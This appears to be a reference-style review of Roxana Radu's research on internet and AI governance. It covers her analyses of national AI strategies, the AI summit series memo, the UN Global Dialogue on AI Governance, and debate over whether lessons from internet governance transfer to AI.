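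This work differs in emphasis from Radu's 2019 book, which stressed routines that people reproduce largely without intending to, such as the Request for Comments. Normfare is a deliberate effort to get others to accept a rule. The two accounts can fit together, since a norm that people once fought for may later become an unquestioned habit. Normfare also covers states, engineers and platforms alike, so researchers can compare campaigns that lawyers, political scientists and anthropologists would otherwise study separately.

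But normfare covers so much that it risks explaining very little. A UN declaration, a technical standard and a platform's content rules all count as norms, although they work in different ways. A government can punish a breach of its law, and a platform can delete a post, while a standard that no manufacturer builds into its products has no effect. Researchers cannot tell whether others will adopt a norm just from knowing that an actor is promoting it. The special issue includes cases of contestation and opposition, so it does not cover only successes. A more demanding test would follow the same proposal through one institution that accepted it and another that did not, and examine why the outcomes differed. Until someone does this, normfare is more useful for identifying what researchers should study than for explaining whose norms are adopted.

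Radu's other articles from this period, as the Blavatnik School of Government lists them, covered legal responses to COVID-19 disinformation (2020), the governance of 5G networks (2021, with Cédric Amon) and digital constitutionalism (2022, with Giovanni De Gregorio). Digital constitutionalism is the application of constitutional principles to power online.

### The EU Cybersecurity Agency's Advisory Group

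Radu also joined the Advisory Group of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The group advises the agency on all its tasks except the certification of products and services, and helps its executive director draft the annual work programme, but it cannot make decisions. Members are unpaid. The agency selected Radu "ad personam", and members selected this way represent neither their country nor their employer and cannot send a substitute (ENISA, 2025).

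Radu is no longer a member of the ENISA group. Her group's mandate ended on 31 July 2025, the date the Blavatnik School of Government gave when it announced her selection. ENISA's *Decision No MB/2025/13* (2025) appointed a new group from 1 August 2025 to 31 January 2028, and Radu is not among its 26 individual members or the 22 people on its reserve list. Her profiles at the Blavatnik School and the university still describe her as a member.

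The new membership is relevant to her book's point that power over expert groups lies largely with whoever picks the experts. Under EU law, the group should represent industry, consumer groups and academics, among others. ENISA chose the group's 26 individual members from about 300 eligible applicants. Of those 26, 22 come from industry and four from universities. The only person in the consumer category is on the reserve list.

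## From internet governance to AI governance

Radu's research on AI began with national strategies. Canada published the first comprehensive one in March 2017, and by June 2020 more than 17 countries had a strategy or at least working papers for one. In *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), Radu compared 12 strategies to find out how states were dividing the governance of AI between themselves and companies.

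### Twelve strategies from 2017–19

She started from a list of every strategy released by February 2019 and kept those that dealt only with AI and were available in English. That left the strategies of Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. She searched the texts for words such as "public interest", "industry" and "responsibility", then read the surrounding passages closely, since relevant statements could appear anywhere from the preamble to the action points. She wanted to know how each government planned to regulate AI and what roles it gave public and private bodies.

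Radu found hybrid governance here too, with public and private actors writing the strategies together before there were any rules. A former start-up entrepreneur led the South Korean committee, which had 25 members from the private sector and five government officials. A former chief executive of Nokia worked with the Finnish drafting team. Industry also generally held at least a third of the seats on the bodies that were to oversee AI afterwards, while campaign and rights groups were less well represented.

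All the governments except China and the United States emphasised ethical principles, and few proposed firm limits on what companies could do. Radu attributed this partly to a fear of stifling innovation. This reluctance reminded her of the internet, which governments had regulated only once security and legal problems were widespread. Instead of setting firm limits, many governments created advisory bodies, such as Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the UK's AI Council, usually with vague mandates. Radu called this "functional indetermination", meaning that governments left open who would do what. This made it hard to tell who would make the rules or be accountable for them.

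She concluded that governments had left these roles open deliberately. Her evidence for the vagueness is good, but the texts alone cannot show that it was intended. Officials may also write vaguely because their ministries disagree, or because they don't yet know what a new technology will require. Interviews with the drafters would help separate these explanations. The sample consisted largely of rich countries that had moved early, and Radu noted that researchers still needed to study strategies from developing countries.

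The finding that ethics came before rules now describes a past period, at least in Europe. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, a binding law that covers four of the 12 countries: Finland, France, Germany and Sweden. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

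### From 12 countries to 25

By August 2024 more than 60 countries had a national AI strategy. Eight of them had published a second one or an updated action plan: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. In a conference paper, *The second generation of national AI strategies* (2024), Radu asked whether these documents further established hybrid governance or reflected "AI nationalism", a term she took from *The Economist*. The documents were published between 2020 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so they show little about how governments responded to it.

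Her next comparison was broader, and appeared in a working paper for the World Bank. The Blavatnik School of Government announced the paper on 25 August 2026 in *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026), and she was due to present a conference paper on the same subject on 10 September. The two papers' descriptions are so similar that the papers most likely report the same research.

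For the conference paper, *Charting the AI Landscape* (2026), Radu assembled a dataset of strategies issued between January 2018 and June 2025, by which time more than 80 countries had one. She analysed 25 countries from different regions and income levels, comparing them on eight themes:

- use of AI in the public sector
- ethics and responsible development
- regulation
- environmental sustainability
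- international cooperation
- public investment
- the business environment
- skills and changes in the workforce

Governments consistently emphasised research capacity and computing infrastructure, and relied mainly on partnerships with companies to pay for them. They differed more on how to stimulate demand. Some offered extensive subsidies, tax credits or government purchasing, while others did little more than mention them. Only a minority aimed to lead on technical standards and hardware, and most deferred to existing international standards. A few devoted sections to "green AI", but the large majority planned to deploy the technology without accounting for its ecological impact.

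The sample is twice as large as in 2021 and much less dominated by rich countries. Ethics, the main finding of the earlier article, is now one theme among eight. Radu's overall conclusion is still largely that governments put innovation first and that hybrid arrangements support this. That result now holds for a wider group of countries, but, as in her book, the concept of hybrid arrangements is loose enough to fit almost any country. The differences over subsidies and standards are more informative because they show where governments have made different choices. Since strategies are statements of intent, comparing them cannot establish how much governments later spent or enforced.

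A rival study, *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023), focuses on these differences. It covered 31 strategies, combining a close reading with topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. In the close reading, the researchers identified 13 functions of the state, from funding research to national security, and grouped them into three roles: development, control and promotion. Every strategy contained all three in different proportions. Post-Soviet and East Asian countries gave most weight to development, with the state heavily involved in innovation. EU countries emphasised control. The UK, the US and Ireland favoured promotion, which leaves the leading role to the private sector.

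The two approaches are partly compatible, since a state can share the work with companies in any of these roles, but they conflict over regulation. Radu wrote in 2021 that governments "from China to Germany" imposed very few limits on AI, whereas the 2023 study found a distinctive European emphasis on control. The AI Act supports the 2023 finding. However, the proportion of a strategy devoted to regulation is a poor measure of how strictly a government will regulate, and the EU's decision to delay its high-risk rules is closer to the priority for innovation that Radu found in 2026.

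### A plan for the AI summits

National strategies do not settle how governments should work together on AI. One answer is the AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK invited 28 participants, including China and the European Union, and they signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia made voluntary safety commitments. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 expected more than 90 countries and added subjects such as culture and the future of work.

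Shortly before Paris, the memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more permanent structure. Radu was one of its 21 secondary co-authors, alongside four primary authors and five main co-authors. According to the author notes, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so the memo is weak evidence of her opinion on any single point.

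The memo examined five elements of the summits' design and made a recommendation on each.

| Element | Options compared | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation, bidding, regional groups, joint hosts | Rotate between regions, with countries in each region bidding; choose hosts two years ahead |
| Secretariat | Light support by the host, a small lasting team, a formal independent office | A small core team that stays on between summits, alongside the host's own staff |
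| Participants | Host decides, fixed membership, core group plus guests, open to all | Two tracks, one for leading AI countries and companies and one for a wider group |
| Agenda | Host decides, parallel workstreams, three successive hosts, steering committee | A plan over several years by successive hosts, with a committee of leading countries |
| Frequency | Yearly with continuing work, about twice a year, yearly with interim meetings | A yearly summit with technical and ministerial meetings in between |

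The sixth recommendation was regular contact with the United Nations and the international network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced AI.

The plan centres on two tracks. Track 1 would negotiate on the most capable AI systems, and Track 2 would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The memo named 16 possible members of Track 1, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. None was from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya belonged to the network of safety institutes. Track 1 would also choose the hosts, and only its members could bid.

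As with the expert groups in Radu's book, much depends on who selects the participants. The memo proposed explicit criteria with periodic reviews, which would be more open than letting each host choose, but existing members would still write the criteria.

### A small club or the United Nations?

Velasco and her co-authors argued for a separate summit series mainly on the grounds that no other forum focused on the most capable systems. A small group can agree more easily, and it can include the few companies that build these systems. Regular meetings also create deadlines. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to present their plans for managing risk by the Paris summit. Without a lasting team, each new host may lose track of such promises or replace the agenda with its own.

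The memo did not recommend a fully formal institution. Hosts had put effort into the summits partly because they could shape them, and too many rules might discourage that effort. Placing a secretariat inside an existing organisation could also reduce trust in the series somewhat. For instance, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could house it, but China is not a member.

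Some of the memo's authors had a stake in this assessment. Henry de Zoete, one of the four primary authors, had led the UK's work on the Bletchley summit. Two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the memo recommended admitting leading AI companies to Track 1. The successes it listed were real, but they were mostly declarations, promises and new institutions, which don't establish that companies handled dangerous systems more safely as a result.

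The main argument for the UN is legitimacy. AI affects people in every country, but most countries would have no say in Track 1. Developing countries had complained about ICANN for a similar reason. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. A separate 40-member scientific panel reports to it. The usual objection, which also appears in the memo, is that specific agreements are hard to reach in such large meetings.

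The meetings of 2026 gave both sides some support. The New Delhi summit in February, the fourth in the series, drew hundreds of thousands of people over six days, according to TIME (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. With that many signatories, the series had lost much of the advantage of a small group but still lacked the UN's universal membership.

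The first UN dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. At a private expert discussion later in July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants were cautiously positive, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

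In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A meeting that reflects what most governments want may therefore give less time to the risks of advanced AI. This is a reason to keep a separate forum for those risks, but a weaker reason to let a few countries run it alone.

Rival groupings pose a problem for both approaches. In June, the United States gathered support from 34 other countries for a statement on AI and economic growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Track 1 would need the United States and China to negotiate seriously with each other. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, but that is weak evidence that they would, because it required nothing of them.

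Radu and 13 co-authors updated the memo in July 2026. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the summit series still depended on informal structures, agendas set by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat, and they again argued for two tracks. Planning had improved, with hosts announced through 2028. Switzerland is preparing the 2027 summit, which it hoped to hold in the second quarter, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*. Switzerland was not on the memo's list of possible Track 1 members, so under a strict reading of the original plan it could not have bid to host.

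### Do the internet's lessons carry over?

Radu compared internet and AI governance at an Internet Governance Forum workshop on 25 June 2025, which she joined online. According to the Forum's official captions, *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), she said that the previous five or six years had produced plenty of ethical principles for AI. She argued that internet governance had gone further over 30 years by building its values into everyday practice and refining them. This recalls her book, in which repeated routines held internet governance together.

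She named four areas where internet governance could help: market concentration, unequal participation, personal data and technical standards. She contrasted the principle of collecting no more data than necessary with AI developers' habit of gathering data in case a machine can later use it. She was also concerned that AI companies were setting their own standards through APIs, the interfaces that connect other software to their systems. She preferred standards that a broader community negotiates and companies then adopt voluntarily.

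The internet's record in these areas is mixed. Radu's studies had found market concentration and unequal participation there too, so on these two points its history is more useful as a warning than as a model. Data protection is a better model, but much of its force comes from European law and the threat of fines, not from the internet's own institutions.

William Drake, a veteran of the early disputes over internet governance, spoke after Radu. He thought the comparison worthwhile but doubted that much would transfer. Internet rules had dealt with a fairly limited set of network operators, while AI has many uses, from medicine to the environment. He did not expect American and Chinese companies to join an AI version of the Internet Engineering Task Force and "hum their support" for voluntary standards. He also saw little prospect in the near term of the binding UN agreements that many developing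 countries wanted.

Drake's most important objection was that the need for states to coordinate was less clear for AI than for radio or telephones. States had cooperated on radio frequencies because their signals would otherwise interfere, and on telephone networks because calls had to cross borders. He warned against assuming that states had to coordinate on AI merely because the technology existed.

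Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and works for a company that has invested heavily in AI, had described one possible reason earlier in the session. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, increasingly need to interact with one another. If two agents interpret an instruction differently, errors can build up as they pass it on. Engineers were therefore developing common protocols for agents and the context in which they work. The internet's founders faced a similar problem, and Radu's argument for openly negotiated standards is strongest here. The argument is less relevant to whether a hospital should trust an AI diagnosis. Alejandro Pisanty suggested at the same workshop that existing rules on medical devices may be a better starting point for that question.

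Even where companies need common standards, they may prefer to write them alone. Digital Watch's *Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) records Pisanty asking why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves. He gave the example of the domain name system, where companies negotiated with civil society and engineers because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules. AI companies in the United States face less pressure of this kind. The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.
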